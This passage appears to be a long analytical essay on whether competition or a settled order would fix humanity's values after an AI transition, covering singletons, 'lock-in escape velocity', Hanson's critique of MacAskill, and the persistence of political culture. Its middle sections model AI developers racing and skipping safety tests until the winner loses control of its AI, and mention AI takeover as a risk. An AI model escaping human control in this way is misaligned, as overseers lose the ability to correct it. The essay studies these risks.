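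In the Price equation's terms, a singleton would remove the selection term and leave the drift term unopposed. But a custom that only slows growth may not harm a singleton, because no rival can exploit it. Protecting such customs is Bostrom's main reason for wanting a singleton. Hanson's argument is stronger if drift threatens survival, for example by shrinking the population or leaving people unable to maintain their technology. Selection might then start again within the singleton, as groups like the Hutterites inherited what was left.

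*Our Big Oops* considers two ways to solve the problem, both difficult and costly. People could change the conditions of cultural evolution so that natural selection again favoured functional cultures. Or something else could replace natural selection in shaping culture, which Hanson calls an "end of culture". The institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* would be an example of the second, since stored minds and their supervisors would decide which changes to allow.

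Hanson has long worried that a world government might decay, destroy its own civilisation or forbid people to settle space. *Beware Competent World Govt* adds the case he now finds most worrying, a world government that is very good at pursuing bad goals. If many places became better governed, those with harmful goals would decline faster, and those with sensible goals would thrive and could replace them. Hanson expects this variety to be useful in the long run, though painful at first. A single world government would have no such neighbours to replace it.

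*Will World Government Rot?* discusses whether global institutions resemble open industries and ecosystems, which keep producing new things, or organisms, firms, empires and software, which decay. Empires have repeatedly risen and fallen. The economist Mancur Olson gave one possible reason: the longer a society is stable, the more interest groups it accumulates, and their bargaining slows every decision. A singleton would have a very long time to accumulate such groups.

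Past empires had outside enemies, mortal rulers and human officials, so their record is weak evidence about an institution that has none of these. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite conflicting evidence about how much mortality matters. Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. But the economist Bryan Caplan argues that replacing dead leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right if a leader's death does more to change a government's values than to end it.

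Software may be the closest comparison. Its files can last forever, but it still decays, becoming harder to use as hardware, other programs and users' needs change and as engineers add repairs on top of earlier ones. Resetting an AI would undo the repairs but would not adapt it to its new surroundings. This kind of decay might end only at technological maturity, when there are no more inventions to adapt to. Until then, the institution would have to keep changing its AIs or stop everyone else from inventing things.

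### Lasting rulers and lasting values

A government's values can change while it stays in power, or outlast it. A dictator who ruled for a million years might be persuaded in the tenth year to hold elections. Another might die after appointing a successor who agreed with every policy. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks the survival of values matters much more than the survival of any ruler or regime. He counts a plan for revising one's values as part of those values.

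MacAskill allows that a world dictator might reflect deeply or give up power, but he doesn't think either is likely. People often improve their moral views because others challenge them, and a dictator doesn't have to listen. MacAskill also expects sadists, narcissists and psychopaths to be overrepresented among those who seize such power. Their subjects might not resist, because a ruler who controls the design of new AIs, and eventually of children, could design them to approve of the regime. This would also remove an ordinary source of moral change, since each generation normally grows up with slightly different views from the last.

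People could also make themselves impossible to persuade. With enough control over their own minds, religious zealots could become certain of their faith and permanently want to stay certain. MacAskill thinks the practice might spread beyond extremists if friends and colleagues expected everyone to prove their loyalty this way.

He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that copies of a person might end up fighting one another, because human goals are partly selfish and each copy might pursue its own happiness. AIs designed to serve a single purpose would probably make a more stable regime than copies of a person who wanted to be in charge.

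A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that first makes its survival very likely for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the periods keep doubling in length, and the risk of losing power is 10% in the first and halves in each later one. The government then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10% per period, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually.

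Under a freer government, values would probably keep changing through politics. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that people have greatly changed their values about work, family, death and international relations. He thinks such changes usually follow a fight between factions, whose winners then explain why everyone should be pleased with the result. If he is right, a society that stays free to change its values may not improve them.

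### Reflection and convergence

The founders' values would matter less if people with very different starting points eventually agreed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think most people might reach fairly similar views if they thought for long enough, especially if careful thought can discover moral truths. Institutions that kept studying ethics would then converge too, and only those that refused to study it could preserve the values they happened to start with. Agreement would not prove them right, because they might all have made the same mistake.

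Founders who were unsure of their values could try to protect the process of thinking about them instead of any particular conclusion. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that resists change except from sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could use loyal AIs to stop coups and still do whatever voters decided. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) proposes something similar for the whole world, a "long reflection" in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could debate for centuries before doing anything irreversible.

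An open system of this kind can close at any time and may never reopen. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that some group would permanently fix its values, the chance that this would have happened would be about 63% after 1,000 years and almost 100% after 10,000. So a society that wanted to keep its options open would also need strong protection against groups trying to make their values permanent.

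### Hanson's criticism of MacAskill

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of that book, Hanson objects that MacAskill treats two very different processes as one. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any change, or competition among many independent powers might continue until the fittest values were the most common. Both would end in stable values, but the founders would matter far more after a takeover, because competition would tend to favour the same values whoever was ahead at the start.

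Hanson also argues that immortality is not enough to produce either a takeover or stable values. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete. Firms, cities and nations can last a long time, but their values often change. He thinks Bostrom's scenario, in which one AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, is the only one in the book that comes close to explaining a takeover, but he doubts it will happen. He adds that any power that did take over would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

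MacAskill's later essay for Forethought avoids most of the confusion. It separates the tools that would give rulers more control over the future, such as immortality and AI-run institutions, from the conditions that would remove threats to their plans, such as global dominance and strong defences. The case for stable values no longer depends on immortality alone, because *AGI and Lock-in* adds resets, supervision and comparison with the original. It also doesn't require one AI to get far ahead of everyone else, since most of the leading powers could set up such an institution by agreement. Finnveden and colleagues expect any meeting with aliens to be billions of years away, and they count values as locked in even if those values last only until then.

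Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. A long reflection would need a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries, and he thinks such a power would make values converge much faster than competition would. He suspects that many supporters of central control believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose an open contest. MacAskill recognises part of this difficulty as the "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop others from making everything permanent. But a government strong enough to stop anyone else from ending the debate could also end it itself.

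## How early would competition have to end, and how likely is that?

A dominant power or a treaty could stop further selection, but neither would undo the selection that had already happened. The winner of a war, or the parties to a settlement, would start the new order with whatever values and resources they had at that moment. If fast growers had already pushed everyone else to the margins, a permanent halt would keep everyone else there.

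Suppose a value type starts with 1% of all resources and grows ten percentage points a year faster than the rest. It would hold about 3% if competition ended after 10 years, about 7% after 20, half after 46, and about 97% after 80. Delaying the end of competition by ten years therefore makes little difference at the beginning but a large one in the middle, where the type's share rises from 50% in year 46 to 73% in year 56.

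The result depends on the accumulated growth difference, D, which is the gap in growth rates multiplied by the number of years it lasts. For a type that starts with 1%,

share = 1/(1 + 99e^(−D))

| D when competition ends | Share the type keeps | Years with a gap of 1 point | Years with a gap of 10 points | Years with a gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 7% | 200 | 20 | 4 |
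| 4.6 | 50% | 460 | 46 | 9 |
| 8 | 97% | 800 | 80 | 16 |

### Why a fast transition leaves less time

The gap between types' growth rates would probably widen as growth sped up. Suppose one type reinvests slightly more than its rivals and so always grows 10% faster than they do: 3.3% a year when they grow at 3%, and 77% when they grow at 70%. Its share of resources would rise from 1% to half in the time its rivals took to double about 66 times. That would take about 1,500 years at today's growth rate, but five and a half years if the rivals doubled every month.

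The economy might reach physical limits first. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses, which allows for about 44 doublings of energy use. If growth stopped there, the type would hold only about 17% of resources, but a type that always grew 25% faster than its rivals would hold about 92%. Physical limits could protect the slower types from a small disadvantage but not a moderate one, and only until someone reached other stars.

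To go from a 1% share to half, a type must grow about 100-fold relative to the others, which could happen within a decade. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, when a leader with self-improving AI reached 100 times its rival's income, it took about ten years on average. The leader in these simulations succeeds because it has better AI, so its values might spread by luck rather than by selection, but a halt would still preserve them.

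Competition can also change what the survivors want. Assadi imagines digital minds that become more focused, enjoy their work more or grow more afraid of underperforming. They also lose traits they no longer need, as whales lost their feet. If these minds later stopped competing and chose their future, they would do so according to their altered values and might see nothing to correct.

### Contenders who cut corners

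The contest to end competition would itself select among values, and it could be over in a few years. Suppose five developers are racing for dominance and all test their AI carefully. Each has a 20% chance of winning, and the winner has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, so each developer has a 19% chance of winning and staying in control.

If one of them skips the tests, it becomes twice as likely to win as any of the others, but its chance of losing control after a win rises to 30%. Its chance of winning and staying in control still rises to 23%, while each careful developer's falls to 16%. The overall chance that the winner loses control rises from 5% to 13%. If all five skip the tests, each has only a 14% chance of winning and staying in control, but any that went back to testing alone would have a chance of about 11%. These figures are invented, but they show how a race can favour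 skipping tests even when doing so often leads the winner to lose control.

Caution can also fail because rivals don't trust each other to be cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. Under some conditions, racing is the only stable outcome. Under others, both states would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each fears that its rival will race to a risky victory while it pauses. A frontrunner that would probably win may pause because it fears a catastrophe. Pausing would then help any follower that feared catastrophe less, unless the frontrunner was far enough ahead to keep its lead while paused.

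Willingness to break rules could help in a similar way. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson compares a bloc that outgrows its rivals, despite the risk of later splitting in the same way, to people who stage a coup even though it makes later coups more likely. Leaders who worried about the precedent might never try.

Those who care about consciousness and enjoyment would not always lose, however. Bostrom argues that a war for resources would probably not set them against everyone who doesn't. Alliances would include members of both groups, and rival coalitions would compete for the support of anyone still uncommitted. If advanced minds could prove that they had bound themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their motives, some who value music and leisure might join the winning side in exchange for permanent protection. Bostrom still considers this a wasteful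 and risky way to reach an order that a singleton could create directly.

### Giving up values in advance

As Bostrom warns, a power that expects to lose may give up what it values long before a rival overtakes it. Changes that would otherwise take a long time could then happen immediately.

Compound growth makes early spending cuts more useful than late ones. At 8% a year, income that a government reinvests now grows about 10-fold in 30 years, while income it reinvests in the last year grows by 8% at most. A government that expects a decisive contest in 30 years therefore has reason to close its theatres now and reinvest the money, even if no rival yet threatens it. If every government cut by the same amount for this reason, their shares of resources would stay the same, and an observer who looked only at shares would not see the selection that had closed the theatres.

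The damage might be temporary. Under Shulman's plan of expanding first and creating happy lives later, the powers would reopen the theatres once the contest was over, but only if they still wanted theatres after decades without them.

Governments today still seem free to make choices that leave them less competitive. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. Relaxing those rules would probably make these countries more competitive, but they haven't done it. He doubts that this freedom will last, because it depends on people living far above subsistence, and population growth could eventually use up that surplus.

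The prospect of a settlement could increase or relieve this pressure. If the powers expected to divide resources according to their strength in ten years, each would have a reason to sacrifice everything else for growth until then. If they expected the division to be based on their strength at some past date, further growth would not increase their shares. But a power that had grown a lot since that date would be less willing to sign.

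### Ten secure years, then twenty

A halt might begin before anyone has the technology to make it permanent. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks it is probably already possible to start a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. In this process, a world government uses each period in which its rule is secure to arrange a longer one. The rulers might at first only keep themselves in office, and fix particular laws later. A world that agreed on a few minimal moral rules could become more rigid in the same way.

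MacAskill expects people in power to try to entrench their rule or ideology, because such attempts are common in history. Pope Innocent III began a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Rapid AI progress would give leaders further reasons to try. Widespread surveillance could protect the public from home-made biological weapons and the government from its opponents. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would also have more to gain from staying in office.

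The process works only if the danger to the regime keeps falling, though it doesn't have to fall as fast as in the earlier example, where the risk of losing power halved in each period. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 3.3% in the next forty, and so on, with 10% divided by the number of the period. The regime then has a 74% chance of lasting through ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 69% chance of lasting about ten million. But since each period is twice as long as the one before, the annual risk has to fall much faster than the risk per period, from about 1% in the first period to about a quarter of 1% in the second. New inventions could easily raise the annual risk, especially in the early decades, when technology would be changing fastest.

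Even if several governments each secured their rule at home, they would still compete with one another, and selection among them might be stronger because their values would change less. MacAskill accepts that one country's values would become permanent only if that country later dominated the world or could keep a stable share of power.

### Assadi's lower bound

Long-run history gives mixed evidence about whether a world government will arise. Assadi notes that the largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to farming societies, then to civilisations and superpowers. A world government could be the next step, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. He also warns against considering only the institutions that exist now. Someone in the year 600 asking which state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa might have considered only the Persian and Byzantine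 empires and missed the rise of Islam.

Coordinating through negotiation may become easier as people get richer. If each extra dollar matters less to them, they have less reason to risk a fight over it. Assadi points out that this depends on present human psychology, which could change.

He combines the three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

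Assadi gives no figures of his own, but as an illustration, probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would give a bound of 21%. He adds that anyone who expects human extinction or an AI takeover to come first should lower the result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of human control. Applying that risk would lower the bound to about 18%.

Assadi aims to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss an evolutionary future. Someone who gave each condition an 80% chance, even after assuming that the earlier ones had failed, would get a bound of 0.8%. Three separate guesses of 80% about the world as it is now can't simply go into the formula, because the distrust that kept governments from uniting or making enforceable agreements might also have led them to invest heavily in weapons that defeat defences.

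The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. This seems too strong. If the strategy-stealing assumption is roughly true, competition would do little to change which values hold power. Technology might keep changing too quickly for any one practice to spread, or growth might reach its physical limits before the fast growers took over. Competition could also lead to a world that many people would have chosen anyway, which would not count as an evolutionary future under Assadi's definition.

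Let q be the probability of an evolutionary future if all three conditions are absent, and w its probability if at least one is present. With the illustrative figures, the total is

0.21q + 0.79w

Assadi's bound sets q at 1 and w at 0. If q is one half and w is 5%, the total is about 14%, which is below the supposed minimum, so the bound depends on the values chosen. It could also be far too low, because a world government might collapse or decline to restrain competition.

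The last factor doesn't belong in the calculation for value selection in the strict sense, because strong defences protect a power's territory but don't stop others from growing faster elsewhere. Without it, the chance that neither a world government nor strong coordination ends the competition is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, twice the original figure.

### Published estimates

Forecasters have studied when AGI will arrive much more than how many powers will remain afterwards. In August 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts from the online platform Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. In 2026, the platform's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives no definitive timeline because such precision would be misleading. It also notes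 that AI may demonstrate an ability well before people deploy it widely, and that society may change later still. Selection would speed up mainly after deployment, when AI workers could turn small differences in investment into large differences in growth.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how widely possible futures differ in value. He attributes most of this fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as permanent institutions and concentrated power.

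A one-third fall in expected variance could come from a one-in-three chance of an event that settled everything, or from events that were certain to settle a third of it, so it does not imply a one-in-three chance that competition will end. A world with several entrenched powers could also account for part of the reduction. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, and considers a global hegemon reasonably likely, but he gives no percentage for either.

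Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more doubtful that anyone will gain a decisive advantage. They cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Davidson's view lies between theirs and MacAskill's. He thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading, but he is unsure whether it would try.

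Sytsma's 2026 simulations come closest to putting numbers on how likely one dominant power is, compared with several competing powers, but they are not forecasts. The leader failed to reach 100 times its rival's income within 20 years in 38% to 61% of runs. Some of these runs tended back toward parity. In the others, the leader's income was on average only about 30% larger than its rival's after 20 years. Few runs ended with a leader that was clearly but not overwhelmingly ahead.

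The simulations also suggest that a follower should negotiate or act early. When the leader's AI could improve itself, a strong campaign to deny the leader chips and infrastructure prevented a 100-fold gap about 25% of the time if it began early, but only about half as often if it began once the leader had five times the follower's income.

### A race between selection and a halt

The chance of an eventual halt means little without a date. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that a victor or a treaty ends the competition. A type that starts with 1% of resources then has the following chance of reaching half before that happens:

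| Annual chance of a halt | Gap of 1 point a year | Gap of 10 points a year | Gap of 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 91% |
| 3% | Almost 0% | 25% | 76% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 1% | 38% |

If values make only a small difference to growth, even a slow and uncertain political process will probably end competition in time. If they change growth by 50 percentage points a year, the powers have less than a decade to end it. Gaps that large are hard to imagine outside the fastest part of the AI transition, and they may not last long enough for any type to reach half.

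The annual chance of a halt would also change over time. It may be highest during the transition, when a short lead can become overwhelming and rivals have the most to fear from each other. If several powers survived the transition intact, each with an economy near its physical limits and weapons that could deter the rest, none could easily defeat the others. A treaty might then be the only way to end the competition, but the powers that had gained most from competing would have the least reason to sign.

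## How much would inherited political culture then matter?

A settled order could preserve beliefs that never helped anyone grow. Some will be the personal beliefs of the people in charge, but many will come from political culture, meaning a society's inherited beliefs and habits about authority, opponents, compromise and rights.

Rulers with opposing doctrines can share a political culture. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Catholic Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Both queens believed that a ruler should decide how her subjects worship. If one of them had gained permanent control of the world, the official creed would have depended on which queen it was, but religious freedom would have been unlikely under either.

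### How culture would enter a settled order

Inherited political culture would matter most obviously through which power wins, or which powers sign a treaty. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, asks whether the future would be better or worse if the United States became hegemonic this century than if China did. He doesn't answer, but aims the question at people who think nobody can predict the distant effects of present events, yet want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the distant future. AIs that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so these people must believe it would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but rule out a similar one about two human powers.

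This is a good argument for taking the question seriously, but it doesn't show that the difference would be large. Human-run futures might all resemble one another far more than any of them resembles a future run by AIs. MacAskill allows for this, but thinks human-run futures still vary dramatically in value. He also expects the winner's form of government to change a great deal over time, so his comparison doesn't assume that either of today's two governments would last forever.

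Culture also affects who may give orders within the winning power, since a country's laws and customs determine who commands its army and could determine who commands its AIs. The customs are more fragile than the laws because they often work only as long as people are willing to defend them. American presidents followed an unwritten rule of serving at most two terms until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940, and the limit became law only in 1951. If AIs replace soldiers and officials, an unwritten rule will restrain them only if someone has put it into their instructions or training.

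Developers and governments already write such instructions. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Chinese rules issued the same year require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". These documents mostly affect how chatbots answer questions. A specification for AIs that run courts, police forces and armies would carry much more of a society's political culture, including its view on whether an AI should obey an unlawful order from the head of state.

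Prevailing beliefs could become permanent even if no government planned it. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If designers give every new mind the moral views of their own time, such progress could stop even in a free society.

### The American founders

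MacAskill uses the political culture behind the US Constitution as an example of one that might last into a settled order. The founders put liberal values into law, and those values have survived and gained power for about 250 years, in modified but recognisable form. MacAskill says only that it seems possible that the United States will win the race to superintelligence and that the new world order will include AGI-enforced institutions based on liberal ideas. The founders would then have steered the distant future in a direction they would have preferred.

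Several things would have to go right for the US Constitution to shape the order that follows an AI transition. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States comes out ahead, a 70% chance that its elected government is then still in control, a 60% chance that this government builds liberal principles into its AIs, and a 50% chance that the principles stay in force. The chance of all four is about 13%. That would be an extraordinary influence for a document written in 1787, since the order it helped shape might last millions of years.

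The US Constitution has lasted partly because people changed it. The original text protected slavery, which an amendment abolished in 1865, and another guaranteed women the vote in 1920. MacAskill compares an AGI-enforced constitution to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the text means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. An AGI that had learned the founders' opinions might have rejected many later readings of the text, while one that had learned to protect the amendment procedure would have accepted both amendments. Either could be considered faithful to American political culture, so the outcome would depend heavily on which parts of that culture the designers chose to preserve.

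The relevant political culture would also be the one in place when the designers worked. An AGI trained in the 2030s would probably learn the Constitution as people understood it then, after whatever had happened to American politics in the meantime.

### When one power wins

A victor need not give its rivals' values any weight, so how it treats its rivals depends on what it believes about opponents. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of all deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. The essay describes many of its classifications as uncertain, and democracies governed only a small part of humanity for most of that period. In a comment on the essay, a co-author argues that the values of whoever holds power matter most. A large imbalance of power produced the Pax Americana when the stronger side had liberal norms,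 but it leads to genocide when that side has a fanatical ideology.

How a democracy treats its own citizens may be a poor guide to how it would treat the rest of the world. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology brought up the anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. Western powers encouraged the killers and supported them with intelligence. A co-author agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but blamed fanatical anti-communism and added that the CIA had to hide its Cold War operations from Congress and the public because they violated liberal principles. Another reader replied that Marxists excuse the crimes of communist governments in much the same way.

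Both sides have a point, but the Indonesian case is especially relevant to a victor. A country's elections, courts and free press mainly protect people who can vote, sue or publish there. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so nearly everyone under a dominant United States would be a foreigner. Unless the victor extended these protections to foreigners, its liberal culture might do little for most of the people it ruled.

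Liberal victors might also want to make their rule permanent. MacAskill points out that leaving the future open can seem morally reckless to anyone with firm convictions. A liberal democracy that left it open would risk a later takeover by fascists, and a fascist regime would likewise fear a takeover by liberals.

### Rulers who would not share power

A single person's character could matter as much as a whole society's culture. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) discuss leaders who are highly narcissistic, psychopathic, sadistic or Machiavellian (habitually manipulating others for their own gain). Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had such traits. Like MacAskill, Althaus and Baumann suspect such people often rise to power, because they crave it and may be better at getting it. The most dangerous ones may also be the hardest to identify,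 because someone with charm and self-control has no need to see a psychiatrist and rarely goes to prison, where psychologists have found most of the psychopaths they study.

A malevolent leader is more likely to take extreme risks, ignore warnings about an AI's safety, and threaten rivals. After a victory, nobody would be left to restrain the leader's cruelty. But Althaus and Baumann say the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as war and political extremism, is fairly weak. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders whose rule ended in disaster. Althaus and Baumann also mention autocrats who ruled comparatively well, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew. These examples suggest that a lot depends on who happens to rule an autocracy.

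Rules about sharing power can greatly reduce that dependence. Suppose one in 20 people who reach high office is malevolent. If a single ruler controls the AIs, there is a 5% chance that the ruler is malevolent. If a council of nine controls them by majority vote, and its members are chosen independently, the chance that at least five are malevolent is about one in 30,000. The real risk would be higher, because one ruthless member might take over the council, as Stalin took over the Politburo. Still, a society's habits about sharing power might matter more than the average character of its politicians.

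Fanatics can be just as dangerous without being selfish, and many are willing to die for their cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes them as absolutely certain of their beliefs, convinced that humanity consists of a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willing to use any means. According to the paper, such fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. A fanatical victor would see no reason to share power with people it considered evil, or to reflect on goals it was already certain were right.

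The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. The share who gave all three answers was 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

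If the six national samples were about equal, each had some 180 people, so any of these figures could easily be off by five percentage points. The figures also don't follow the usual political divisions, since Pakistan is in the same group as Britain and the United States. If a random citizen became world dictator, their country might double the risk that they held these views, but the risk would not be negligible in any country.

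The essay classifies only three authoritarian states as clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they produce about 0.5% of global output, so none is likely to dominate the world. Fanaticism also has practical disadvantages. The Nazis drove out many of their best scientists and dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", which contributed to the failure of their nuclear programme.

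A greater danger is that fanatics might take over a leading power. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi Party and the Holocaust. An autocracy is easier to turn into a totalitarian state than a democracy is, because the means of central control already exist. Inherited political culture could matter a great deal here, because it would determine how many institutions a fanatical movement had to defeat.

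### What each side would bring to a treaty

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a Metaculus forecast of a 74% chance that several powers will remain after transformative AI. In that case, a settled order would probably have to come from a treaty, and more than one political culture would shape it.

A treaty could leave each power free to govern its own territory. Suppose one power has 60% of all resources and lets people criticise the government, while its rival has 40% and forbids criticism. If they fight and the first has a 60% chance of winning, there is a 60% chance that everyone will be free to criticise and a 40% chance that nobody will. If they instead divide the world in proportion to their resources, criticism will certainly be allowed in 60% of it. The expected amount of freedom is the same, but dividing the world preserves both political cultures.

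The survivors could include very cruel cultures. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 4.1 billion galaxies are reachable. If these were divided up and the three fanatical states kept their 0.5% share, they would get about 20 million galaxies. Other powers might not intervene there. North Korea's weapons already help deter outsiders from stopping its abuses. Many people also oppose intervention on principle, because they value national sovereignty or consider intervention colonialism.

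Other terms would have to apply to everyone, such as a limit on growth or a rule against extortion. Each side could refuse to sign, so these rules would reflect both cultures, weighted by bargaining strength. Suppose the rule on some question can lie anywhere from 0, the weaker power's ideal, to 100, the stronger power's ideal. If the talks fail, the stronger power expects a result worth a points and the weaker one expects b points. In the simplest version of a solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, each side gets what it could expect without a deal, and they split the remaining gain equally. The rule then ends up at

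a + (100 − a − b)/2

In Fearon's example, war is worth 50 points to the stronger power and 30 to the weaker, so the rule would be at 60. If the stronger power could credibly threaten to make failure to agree worth only 10 to its rival, the rule would move to 70, even if the stronger power were no richer or better armed than before.

A treaty can therefore favour the side with fewer scruples if its threats are more readily believed. Althaus and Baumann cite research in which people with narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits used hard tactics more at work, including threats of punishment. A fanatic who threatens to start a world war is also more believable than a friendly democratic prime minister. But a frightening reputation can ruin a negotiation, as Hitler's did with the Allies. He had cooperated with Stalin for almost two years before attacking the Soviet Union.

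### Antisemitism in German towns across six centuries

How much inherited culture matters depends partly on how long it lasts. In 1348–50, when the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, many German towns accused their Jewish residents of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), tested whether the same towns were more hostile to Jews almost 600 years later. Of the 325 towns they found that had a Jewish community in both periods and clear records of what happened during the plague, 235 had had a pogrom.

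| Measure of antisemitism | Towns without a plague pogrom | Towns with a plague pogrom |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi vote in May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 residents | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Towns with an attack on a synagogue in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

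Direct contact between the groups can't explain this pattern, because Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and didn't return in large numbers until the seventeenth century. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that plays, church carvings and festivals helped sustain the hostility. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a 1337 attack on its Jews every year until 1968.

The most striking difference in the table depends on only 20 pogroms in the 1920s. Nineteen took place in towns that had a plague pogrom and one in a town that did not. If one more had taken place in a town without a plague pogrom, the ratio between the two rates would have fallen from about seven to less than four. A plague pogrom also poorly predicts what a particular town did later, since more than 90% of the towns that had one saw no pogrom in the 1920s. Plague pogroms, town size and religious make-up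 together account for only about 4% to 10% of the variation in pogroms, votes and attacks on synagogues.

Hostility persisted less in cities open to outsiders, such as the Hanseatic League's trading cities and cities that grew quickly after 1750. If immigration weakens inherited attitudes, the arrival of billions of AI minds might weaken them much more, unless designers gave those minds the same attitudes.

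### Doubts about the statistics

Research on historical persistence can find false links because neighbouring places tend to resemble one another. Two unrelated features, such as medieval heresy trials and modern incomes, will each form large patches on a map that may overlap by chance. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, generated pairs of random patterns and tested whether one seemed to predict the other. One set of simulations used the locations of interwar German towns and patterns in which places resembled each other up to about 300 kilometres apart. Almost a quarter of the tests gave a t-statistic, a measure of how clearly a link stands out from chance, above five. Under the usual assumptions, that should happen less than once in a million tests. Kelly then checked 27 published persistence studies and found that only about a quarter of their results held up.

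In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly checked 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half after simple corrections for geographical trends. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, applied a stricter method to 30 studies, and only two remained significant at the usual 5% level.

The study of German towns did better than most. It reported a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 1% of the time. Simple corrections for geography left this unchanged, but the stricter method raised it to 0.07, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Voigtländer and Voth also compared towns with their nearest neighbours, typically about 20 miles away. Towns with a plague pogrom were still about eight percentage points more likely to have one in the 1920s, which is hard to explain by differences between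 regions. Conley and Kelly stress that failing their test doesn't rule out an effect, because the data may be too weak to reveal it.

The German result may well be real, but it is evidence only that some local attitudes can last for centuries, not that a whole political culture usually does. Voigtländer and Voth themselves note that attitudes toward homosexuality, working women and premarital sex have changed radically since the 1960s.

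### Institutions can remake a culture

Germany also provides evidence that institutions can change attitudes within a lifetime. After 1945, East Germans lived under a communist government that intervened heavily in the economy. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared East and West Germans using surveys taken after reunification. East Germans were more in favour of state intervention and redistribution, even after allowing for differences in economic circumstances. The gap was especially large for older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer.

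The gap was also closing. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that East German views would match West German ones after one to two generations. So the differences that about 45 years of separate institutions had created between people who once shared a culture might disappear within another few decades. But the study covers attitudes to the welfare state, and beliefs about authority or minorities may change more slowly.

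The division of Korea is a more extreme case. North and South Koreans inherited the same political culture, but the North became a totalitarian state and the South eventually became a democracy, with incomes more than 20 times as high. Public opinion can also change quickly under the same regime. In Russian polls, approval of Stalin's historical legacy rose from 28% in 2012 to 63% in 2023, after years of state propaganda.

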